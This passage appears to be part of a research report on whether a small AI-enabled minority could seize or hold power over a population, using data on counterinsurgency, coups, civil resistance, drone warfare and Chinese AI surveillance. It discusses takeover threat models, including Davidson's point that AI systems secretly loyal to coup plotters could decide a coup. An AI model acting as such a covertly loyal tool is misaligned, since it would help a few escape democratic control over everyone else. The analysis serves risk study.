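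In the city of Sharqat, a river divided the two areas. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th visited the western half only now and then. As lawlessness grew in the west, the mayor asked that the 101st take over the whole city. The occupation authorities refused because they did not want to set a precedent.

But the two areas were not equally difficult. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, which is near Saddam Hussein's birthplace and was home to many of his generals. Much of the evidence comes from the 101st's own records and from a survey of 25 soldiers and marines. One of the researchers had also served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison "suggestive, not definitive".

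Even the 101st's success depended on how long people expected it to stay. Its officers noticed that they received fewer tips as the end of their tour approached, because informers did not want to be left exposed when a new division arrived. An AI-enabled minority might have an advantage here if people believed it would stay.

### MacDonald's challenge and later tests

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that the politics around armies changed, and disputes the idea that armies became worse at fighting insurgents. Nineteenth-century colonial governments had strong political will, few foreign powers opposing them, many local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. These advantages gave them the time and resources to respond to revolts. Their twentieth-century successors faced apathetic publics at home and hostile superpowers abroad, lost their collaborators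 and had fewer options.

This disagreement matters for an AI-enabled minority, which would start at a disadvantage if relying on machines is itself the problem. If the problem is political instead, a minority with no voters to please and no rival powers to arm its opponents might recover much of the advantage that the colonial governments had lost.

Lyall and Wilson's results support parts of both explanations. More mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones in the same decade, which is hard to explain by the general decline of empire. But when insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border, the state's estimated chance of victory fell by 87 per cent, a larger effect than that of mechanisation. Foreign occupiers also did worse than governments fighting at home. The evidence about voters is weaker, because more democratic states did worse after 1945 but the type of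 government made no clear difference over the whole period from 1800.

If mechanised armies cannot tell rebels from civilians, as the argument about information implies, they should kill more civilians. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) tested this using conflicts from 1989 to 2016, measuring mechanisation by the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in a government's army. It found no link between mechanisation and the number of civilians whom government forces deliberately killed, but rebels killed more civilians when they faced a more mechanised army.

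Mehrl suggests that two effects may offset each other. Mechanised armies have less information, which leads to more indiscriminate killing, but they also fight better, which persuades civilians to side with them and reduces the need for coercion. The rebels then lose support and use violence to get supplies and keep civilians silent. Mehrl would have found the same result for government forces if neither effect existed, so it does not confirm the argument about information. Because the study measures killings, it also cannot show who won. Mehrl notes that Caverley and Sechser (2017) found longer and less successful campaigns where armies were more mechanised, but that many soldiers still consider armoured vehicles decisive against insurgents.

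### What the win rates leave out

Most of the "strong" sides in these datasets had large societies behind them, as the colonial armies did, but an AI-enabled minority would not. Suppose 10,000 people with 10 million fighting machines face 8 billion people with 20 million soldiers. Even if each machine counts as a soldier, Arreguin-Toft's formula makes the majority 800,000 times as powerful, after halving the majority's figure, so the minority is the weak side. Weak sides won 51 per cent of the conflicts between 1950 and 1999, his latest period, and someone who applied that rate mechanically would give the minority the same chance of victory.

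That would be an absurd forecast, but using the same 51 per cent as the majority's chance is equally wrong. During the Vietnam War, the United States had about 200 million people, while North and South Vietnam together had about 40 million. The American defeat therefore shows that a smaller population can sometimes outlast a larger one, not that a majority can defeat a minority.

When Lyall and Wilson report that great powers won 40 per cent of their later wars against insurgents, they count draws as losses. In a draw, the state granted some but not all of the rebels' demands. The Colombian movement M-19, for example, laid down its arms and became a political party, and rebels in Djibouti disbanded in return for two cabinet seats. Both governments stayed in power, so the other 60 per cent of outcomes include cases in which the rebels did not overthrow the government.

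The lists also leave out many of the worst defeats. Lyall and Wilson say that their 105 cases from before 1900 are surely an undercount, especially of insurgent groups whose whole societies the state destroyed. Their rule that each side must suffer at least 100 casualties also excludes wars in which one side could kill while hardly being touched. Extermination and one-sided slaughter are among the outcomes that matter most when one side has machines the other cannot damage, yet they are the ones these statistics are least likely to record. (Mehrl likewise drops the killings in Rwanda in 1994, because they were so numerous that they would have dominated his results.)

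Foreign powers could also go home. The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam at the peak in 1969. It withdrew its last combat troops in 1973, and North Vietnam's army took Saigon two years later. In Afghanistan, it signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 and completed its withdrawal in August 2021. Both defeats were costly and humiliating, but neither threatened the American government's control of the United States. A minority that ruled the whole world would have nowhere outside the conflict to retreat to.

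Having more at stake does not guarantee that a side will fight to the end. The Afghan government's forces had about 300,000 members on paper and far more to lose than the Americans, but they collapsed within weeks as the Americans left. Soldiers may stop fighting when they think their side is finished. States other than great powers also won 33 per cent of their wars against insurgents, even though many of these states were fighting on their own soil.

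### How many soldiers control a population

Occupying armies use a rule of thumb to estimate how many troops they need for a given population. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that Britain had needed about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and in Northern Ireland. Ordinary policing in the United States takes about two or three officers per 1,000. Quinlivan concluded that some countries have too many people for an outside power to stabilise. The US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 per 1,000 as a rough minimum.

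At Quinlivan's ratio of 20 per 1,000, controlling 8 billion people would take 160 million soldiers and police, more than a hundred times the active strength of the US armed forces. The 10 million machines that might win a battle against humanity would provide only 1.25 per 1,000. To rule the world with human forces at Quinlivan's ratio, a group of 10,000 people would need 16,000 armed collaborators for each member.

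Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule against 171 campaigns since the First World War in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). Counterinsurgents with more troops per inhabitant tended to do better, but the relationship was modest, and he found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or any other ratio, above which success became likely. The figure of 160 million therefore indicates only scale, and a minority with half as many troops would not necessarily fail.

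Individual cases depart widely from the rule. In 1969 the Americans and South Vietnamese together had roughly 80 soldiers per 1,000 people in South Vietnam, four times Quinlivan's figure, though they were also fighting North Vietnam's regular army. In northern Iraq the 101st had about three soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and the 4th had five, yet the 101st faced fewer attacks. The East India Company held India in 1857 with little more than one soldier per 1,000 people, although it nearly lost the north.

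How many troops a ruler needs therefore depends on how many people are resisting, how much the troops know, and what the ruler wants to control. A minority that guarded only its own sites could largely ignore the size of the population elsewhere.

### If surveillance could identify the fighters

The wars that Lyall and Wilson studied had all ended by 2006, so they cannot show how AI surveillance would change such conflicts. We can only infer an answer from the mechanism Lyall and Wilson proposed. They thought no technology could replace the knowledge soldiers gained by talking to people. Systems that could follow everyone's movements, read their messages and understand their languages might replace it. Evidence from recent wars and repression can help show whether such systems work. If they do, a mechanised army could gain this knowledge without relying on those conversations.

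The 101st got better information than the 4th but lost more than twice as many soldiers, because its troops walked among the people they were trying to understand. Surveillance could give a minority this information without exposing its soldiers to that danger. The minority could then punish only active rebels, which would make staying out of the rebellion the safe choice again. It might need far fewer than 160 million soldiers, and guerrillas would lose the protection of hiding among civilians, on which their success has largely depended.

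The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose one person in a thousand is an active rebel, or 8 million people worldwide, and the system classifies 99 per cent of rebels and 99 per cent of innocent people correctly. It would flag nearly 8 million rebels and 80 million innocent people, so about ten in eleven of those flagged would be innocent. Acting on its results would repeat the 4th's mistake on a far larger scale. For only one in ten of those flagged to be innocent, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 9,000. A minority could improve the results with further checks, but people who knew about the system would try to mislead it.

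Identification is also of little use against an open mass strike like that of the South African miners, because the strikers are not hiding.

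## Statistics of coups and mass uprisings

A small part of an army can take over a country in a day, whereas wars against guerrillas often last for years. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other people inside the state to remove its leader, and about half of such attempts succeed. Mass uprisings pit many people against a small ruling group, but their success also depends largely on what the ruler's soldiers do.

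### Why soldiers back the likely winner

For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book. They wanted to protect themselves and their men, so they tried to work out who would win. Singh rejects the view of some scholars that a coup is a small battle, which the better organised side wins. He also rejects the view of others that it is an election among officers, each of whom supports the side he agrees with.

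Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Plotters succeed by making their victory look certain. Singh therefore thinks that when they seize a broadcasting station, claiming that the army has already joined them matters far more than arguing for their cause. Generals also have a better chance of success than captains, partly because they have more influence over what other officers believe.

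The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how expectations can matter more than military power. According to Singh, the plotters had far stronger forces than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost sure that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the Russian parliament.

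### How a tenth of an army can win

In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Singh's theory to explain how plotters can win with a tenth of an army.

Suppose an army has 100 battalions of equal strength. Ten join a coup, the commanders of sixty would prefer to defend the government, and the commanders of thirty will accept whoever wins. Under Lanchester's square law, the sixty would have 36 times the strength of the ten if they fought together.

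But each of the sixty commanders knows only his own preference. Joining a successful defence is worth 1 to him, and staying in barracks is worth 0. Resisting almost alone would mean prison or death, which he values at −4. If p is the chance that enough others will resist, the average value of resisting is:

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is above zero only if p exceeds 0.8. The plotters have announced that the army supports them, and nobody has contradicted them, so the commander puts p at 0.5. Resisting is then worth −1.5, so he stays in barracks. The other 59 reason the same way. Each takes the others' silence as a sign of support for the coup, which makes him even less willing to act. The ten battalions win although six times as many would have preferred to stop them.

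Now suppose a respected general announces on the radio that he is resisting. Every commander hears him and knows that the others have heard him too. If this raises p to 0.9, resisting is worth 0.5, and all sixty battalions move against the coup. The broadcast has given the commanders common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. It has not changed their opinions of the government. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe.

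Davidson thinks a similar calculation would apply to AI systems. If 10 per cent were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent could be enough for a coup to succeed.

Orbach accepts that coordination matters, but disputes Singh's conclusion that ideology and civilians matter little. In Berlin on 20 July 1944, the conspirators against Hitler assured other officers that the whole army was with them. Both sides believed that German soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the plot collapsed after the news that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the city centre, and some undecided officers were considering joining them. After the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, no important officer could support it any longer.

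These two cases fit Singh's mechanism better than his conclusion about ideology. A German officer who despised Hitler could still expect his men to obey Hitler. Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is a harder case for Singh, because civilians changed the result. The plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

Singh's evidence also has limits. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that in one of his cases loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

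### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled the most widely used list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They began with 2,141 possible coups from fourteen earlier datasets and removed cases such as rumours, riots, rebel attacks and foreign invasions. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) gives later totals from the same project. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and records conspiracies that never became attempts.

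| Dataset | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950 to October 2023 | 492 | 245 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center, including known conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

The totals may soon change because Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the data. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers in that attempt fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours in the capital. The defence ministry then claimed to have regained control.

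The success rate for attempts overstates a plotter's chances, because the police break up some plots before they become attempts. The Cline Center counts 281 conspiracies, but only those that became known. Powell and Thyne exclude plots, partly because governments invent them to justify arrests.

Attempts are also rare. reddylee's *Coups and Regimes* compares a slightly earlier total of 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years since 1950. On average, a country faced about one attempt every 25 years and one successful coup every 50, or about a 2 per cent chance of a successful coup each year. But few countries are close to this average. Jonathan Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the world's poorest countries.

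Holding power for seven days is closer to battlefield victory than to lasting control. In Mali, Assimi Goïta led a coup in August 2020 and another nine months later against the transitional government he had helped set up. Both count as successes, though neither ended rule by a small group. The statistics are therefore evidence that a few people can seize a state, and also that the people around a ruler can remove him.

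Powell and Thyne also exclude 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers the law does not give him. A president's inner circle that used AI to escape the control of courts and parliament would therefore not appear in these figures. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but are more vulnerable to this slower kind.

### Uprisings with and without violence

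In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied how often mass campaigns defeat the people in power. They examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

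By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeded. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) brought the comparison to a wide audience, and its examples included the Philippines in 1986 and Georgia in 2003. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mainly to participation. More people can join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 150,000 more active members than the average violent one.

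The comparison does not prove that rebels would double their chances by disarming. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, in which case their campaigns would fail more often whatever methods they used. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* reports Alexei Anisin's criticism that the dataset omits failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. He also says it ignores unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing and burning cars, which was pivotal in some revolutions. Chenoweth and Christopher Shay have since widened the dataset and corrected some errors.

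The threshold of 1,000 participants matters even more for the claim that the many win in the end, because the 53 per cent success rate covers only campaigns that had already organised.

Even when an uprising wins within a year of its peak, the majority may later lose power. Egypt's protesters brought down Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, but the army took power again in July 2013.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

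Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if it mobilised at least 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) describes how a TED talk spread the finding. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) quotes an organiser who said it had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. The Center for American Progress also lists Brunei in 1962, where British troops defeated an armed revolt.

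In both failures, the ruler could use soldiers who did not belong to the population that had risen against him. Bahrain's ruling family, which belongs to the Sunni minority, had largely kept the Shia majority out of the security forces and recruited Sunnis from abroad. Saudi and Emirati forces also came to its aid in March 2011.

Chenoweth presents the 3.5 per cent figure as a description of past campaigns, and warns that reaching it without wider public support does not guarantee success. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it. Organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as size, and often have to come first. The Commons Library, which collects these warnings, also cites Chenoweth's view that the people in the streets are usually only a small part of a campaign's support.

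Politics Outdoors asks what circumstances would allow so many people to protest peacefully. Singh's reasoning about soldiers suggests that people are more willing to join when they think the regime is about to fall, so a huge crowd may partly reflect the regime's weakness. A movement that somehow brought out 3.5 per cent of the population against a secure regime might not get the same result.

A share of 3.5 per cent is very hard to reach in a large country. In the United States it would be about 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School (2025) reports that between 2 million and 4.8 million people, roughly 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the population, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025. For the whole world, 3.5 per cent would be 280 million people, and no campaign in the data was global.

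### Why fewer uprisings now succeed

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent campaigns. In 2022 the New York Times reported, using Chenoweth's data, that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen further, to about one in six. Some of the movements that recently failed may still succeed a few years later.

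Chenoweth's first explanation is that campaigns have become smaller. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements have also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which do more damage to a regime. Social media can bring out a crowd within days, but the crowd may have no organisation to rely on when the police respond.

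Another explanation is that rulers have learned to provoke protesters into violence, blame foreign agents, flood the internet with false stories and identify organisers from their phones. Digital repression, which now includes facial recognition, may also stop many campaigns before they reach 1,000 people. If so, the success rates understate its effect because they leave out those campaigns.

Later movements may also have faced tougher opponents, because the weakest regimes had already fallen. More campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, and some may have been weaker ones that would not have started before social media.

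The data do not yet distinguish well between these explanations. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time, and challenges studies that assume it is constant. An average over the whole twentieth century is therefore a poor guide to how a movement would fare today, especially against an AI-enabled minority.

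### Defection

Coups and uprisings succeed when enough of the people who carry out a ruler's orders stop obeying. Coup plotters try to convince soldiers that the ruler is finished, and the crowd in an uprising can convince them of the same thing. East German officials had kept their state running for forty years, but it collapsed within weeks in 1989 after hundreds of thousands of people filled the streets and saw how many others wanted change.

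In Krugman's interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), Chenoweth applies the idea to everyone a ruler relies on, including businesses, trade unions, churches and officials. Refusing to cooperate can be enough, even if they do not change sides. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, unions called people to parliament and threatened a general strike. Chenoweth thinks this convinced the generals that the plan would fail. Parliament also voted unanimously within hours to end martial law, so the unions were not the only reason it collapsed.

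The order of events varies. In the Philippines in 1986, the defence minister and a senior general rebelled first. Huge crowds then protected them, and the troops President Marcos sent against them refused to attack. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the protests came first, and the prime minister fled after the army told her its soldiers would not enforce a curfew.

An uprising in Madagascar became a coup in October 2025, when an elite army unit sided with young protesters and the president fled, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*. The same unit had helped bring him to power in a coup in 2009.

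Several studies have examined how much defection matters. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205, or about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32 and public pressure for democracy forced out another 30. Sharon Nepstad's *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) compares successful movements in East Germany, Chile and the Philippines with failures in China, Panama and Kenya, and emphasizes whether the security forces stayed loyal.

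These studies can't show exactly how much of the uprisings' success is due to defection. Soldiers are more likely to desert a regime they think is already falling, so some defect because the uprising is succeeding. A regime can also give way without its soldiers defecting. South Africa's army stayed loyal while the government negotiated the end of white rule.

In Syria, a loyal core of the army, with help from Iran and Russia, kept Bashar al-Assad in power for more than thirteen years after the uprising of 2011 began. Assad's family belonged to the Alawite minority, about a tenth of the population, and Alawites held many of the key commands in the army. Thousands of other soldiers deserted, but the core units kept fighting. When rebels attacked in late November 2024, Assad's foreign supporters did little, and his army collapsed in less than two weeks.

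The evidence on uprisings supports La Boétie's argument about obedience much better than the idea that a population can overwhelm its rulers by numbers alone. In a country of 50 million, 2 per cent of the population is a million people, enough to fill the capital but not to defeat a modern army that is willing to keep shooting. When they win, it is usually because some of the soldiers refuse to shoot and many of the people who stayed at home support them.

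The success rates would therefore be weak evidence of how a minority would fare if its forces were machines that could not defect. The people commanding the machines could still turn on one another, as the colleagues of dictators often have, but the winner might take over the machines.

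## Drones and AI surveillance in recent wars and repression

In October 1945, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group and muskets, rifles and hand grenades in the second. He thought Ethiopians and others could fight for their independence because rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle. In his view, every advance in weapons since the rifle had helped the state, and only a weapon that did not need huge factories could reverse the trend. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

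In 2014 the economist Noah Smith predicted that once self-directing drones cost less than infantry, the few would be able to do whatever they wanted to the many. His essay *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* argues that guns gave ordinary people power because almost anyone could learn to shoot and armies needed many people to carry guns, so that even Stalin and Mao needed some popular support. Smith noted that drones still had human operators, but he expected them to fight by themselves within a couple of decades.

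The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Every cheap weapon on Orwell's list needs a person to use it, and so does a 500-dollar drone that has a pilot. If the drone needs no pilot, its low price helps whoever can buy the most drones, and that could be a very small group. Recent wars can therefore help decide between Orwell and Smith, because they show how many people drones still need and how quickly opponents learn to counter them.

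### Ukraine

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of the deaths and injuries on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*.

Ukrainian figures vary more. The General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or badly wounded in September 2026 and attributed 71 per cent of them to drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) gives 96 per cent for March. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says drones carry out 95 per cent of all strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). All these figures come from one side in the war. Ukrainian units also earn points,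 which they exchange for more equipment, when they can prove a hit on video. Drones film their own hits, unlike artillery shells, so the count may be biased towards drones.

Drones have made it very hard for either army in Ukraine to advance. They can find and hit vehicles up to about 20 kilometres from the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia took 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. The Latvian service thinks drones make a breakthrough by either side less likely, which leaves Western aid and political support as the decisive factors.

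This supports Orwell up to a point. Ukraine has less than a third as many people as Russia, and it has destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars with drones that cost a few hundred. But Ukraine is a state with an arms industry and rich allies. President Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones had hit 819,737 Russian targets the year before, and that most of the drones were made in Ukrainian factories (hirado.hu, *Ukrajnai háború*, 2026). The government says these factories made more than two million drones in 2024. At 500 dollars each, two million drones would cost a billion dollars, which is cheap for a state at war but far beyond the means of most rebel movements.

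Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a lead in drones for long. Ukraine used them to great effect in the first years of the war. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judged that the advantage had moved to Russia from late 2024, but by the spring of 2026 even pro-war Russian commentators were acknowledging Ukraine's success. Ukrainian strikes on targets well behind the front had risen from 41 in January to 115 in March. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes a similar contest in the air war, in which Russia attacked with conventional and jet-powered drones and Ukraine developed interceptor drones. An AI-enabled minority that relied on better drones might have to renew its lead every year. However, Russia and Ukraine had factories and foreign suppliers to help them catch up, which a disarmed population would lack.

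Smith's self-directing army has not appeared in Ukraine, where Fedorov is still calling for an "Army of Robots". People steer most attack drones there by radio or optical fibre, although software can guide some of them over the last stretch if jamming breaks the link.

A drone unit can nevertheless do far more damage than an infantry unit of the same size. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told The Economist that his units cause more than a third of Russian losses with 2 per cent of the armed forces' personnel. If he is right, each of his people accounts for about 25 times as many Russian losses as the average member of the rest of the armed forces. But he was praising his own units, which depend on the infantry holding the line in front of them. Even so, his figure supports a weaker version of Smith's forecast, in which an army still needs people to fight, but fewer of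 them.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's civil war is closer to a contest between a population and a small group that rules it by force. The army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and crushed the protests that followed. Students, programmers, farmers and delivery riders then fled to the forests and border areas and took up arms, though they had few guns and no aircraft.

Myanmar's rebels used drones in place of an air force. ACLED, which records political violence, dates the first rebel drone strike to December 2021 and has since counted more than 2,100, at over 600 places, according to NDTV's *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*. The rebels used drones made for photography or farming, which often came across the Chinese and Thai borders, and built others from parts sold online. A former bus driver led one of the drone units. These drones were close to the weapon Orwell had hoped for,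 one that did not depend on huge concentrations of industry. They did depend on Chinese industry, but almost anyone could buy its products.

The army then copied the rebels, expanding its own drone fleet and using it to follow and attack them, and the rebels began to jam or shoot down the army's drones. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, one of the country's ethnic armed groups, brought down drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged air defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* (2026). In November, near Myawaddy on the Thai border, the army turned to first-person-view attack drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. Resistance officials quoted in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) say the army had suffered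 heavy infantry losses. It had also stopped shelling the area because stray rounds had landed in Thailand.

The army also uses paramotors, which are even simpler aircraft. A paramotor is a paraglider with an engine on the pilot's back, and the pilot drops mortar shells by hand. In October 2025, one killed at least 24 people at a candlelit vigil, according to The Independent's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians*. Paramotors are slow and easy to hit, so the army mostly sends them where local militias are weak or absent. The strong can also use the cheap weapons that Orwell thought helped the weak, and these weapons work best against people who can't defend themselves.

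On 10 September 2026 six rebel drones attacked the Tada-U air base near Mandalay. State media claimed that the defences stopped all six and prevented any damage, yet the civilian airport next to the base was still closed two days later. AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea* says the attack ended the army's monopoly on air power, but it also cites ACLED's finding that air power remains the army's clearest advantage. After nearly five years of drone strikes, the rebels had made Myanmar much harder to rule but had not overthrown the army.

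The rebels could get drones because the army did not control the factories, the online shops or the whole border. A minority that ruled the world could try to control all three, as the Sultanate of Zanzibar once restricted gunpowder. That would mean stopping people from buying motors, batteries and cameras, which have many peaceful uses.

### The 2026 war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with many other senior officials. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon claimed over 2,000 targets in four days. The coalition against Islamic State had needed about six months to strike that many, as Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, points out in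 *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (Banker, 2026).

Part of this speed came from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software, which used Anthropic's AI model Claude. Maven combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, finds and ranks possible targets, helps choose a weapon for each, and assesses the damage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said AI tools had cut some of this work from hours or days to seconds, according to CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*. Mint's *How AI is turbocharging the war in Iran* reports that Israel had prepared for years by watching Tehran through hacked traffic cameras and listening to officials' communications, and that it increasingly used AI to sort what it collected.

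People still reviewed the targets, but Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that they had very little time. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to media reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and it is unclear how much AI contributed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Faster targeting does not solve the identification problem if the underlying information is wrong.

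The bombing did not stop Iran from hitting back. Iran had so many drones, scattered so widely, that many survived, and mobile launchers for short-range missiles survived despite constant surveillance. In July Cooper reported that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting. Its attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, by common estimates, while some of the missiles used against them cost millions.

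Iran also used the threat of attack to block most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. A British naval monitoring centre recorded at least 30 incidents there in October, the most in any month of the war, according to Rotativo's *Irán ordena cerrar «cada día más» el estrecho de Ormuz* (2026). CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Ships still made 114 passages with American help between 19 and 21 November. Meanwhile, the United States blockaded Iran's ports and the Iranian currency fell to record lows, according to Al Bayan's *طهران تُلاعب الأمريكيين بورقة «هرمز»*.

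The regime survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. In June Mojtaba claimed to have dealt Iran's enemies a "decisive blow", according to Al-Monitor's *Iran leader says dealt enemies 'decisive blow' in Mideast war* (2026). That month the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but by November talks had stalled and they were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable.

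The war counts against the majority's case in one respect. Attackers with the world's most powerful air force and years of surveillance killed Iran's ruler and many of his deputies on the first day, yet the small group that ruled the country stayed in power. Rebels with far fewer means could expect even less from an assassination. But the regime still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers and police who obeyed it, and an AI-enabled minority with only a few members might find it much harder to survive the loss of its leaders.

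The war also suggests that ruling a population with remote weapons alone would be difficult. American planners had long thought that toppling the Iranian regime quickly would take ground troops, and AI-assisted bombing did not prove them wrong. The war became so unpopular in the United States that even President Trump acknowledged it had probably contributed to his party's losses in the November elections. A minority that ruled without elections, however, would not face that electoral pressure.

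### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence on the everyday control of civilians comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. These purchases included 28,023 contracts between police or other security bodies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

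Local police bought more of this AI after unrest in their area. Because they buy it where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with more and less surveillance would mislead. The researchers instead identified combinations of local weather and same-day unrest elsewhere in the country that made local unrest more likely. They then checked whether these conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

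An increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical difference between places) in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of such conditions by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

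The size of the effect is uncertain, since the margin of error around the first estimate runs from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather varied by chance, police did not buy AI at random, so places with more of it may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Very few can have been serious attempts to end Communist Party rule. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

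A reduction of this size would delay a regime's fall without preventing it. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and surveillance prevents a quarter of the attempts that might have ended it. The yearly chance of falling drops to 1.5 per cent, and the regime's chance of lasting a century rises from 13 to 22 per cent. If surveillance prevents half of the attempts, the regime's chance of lasting a century is 37 per cent.

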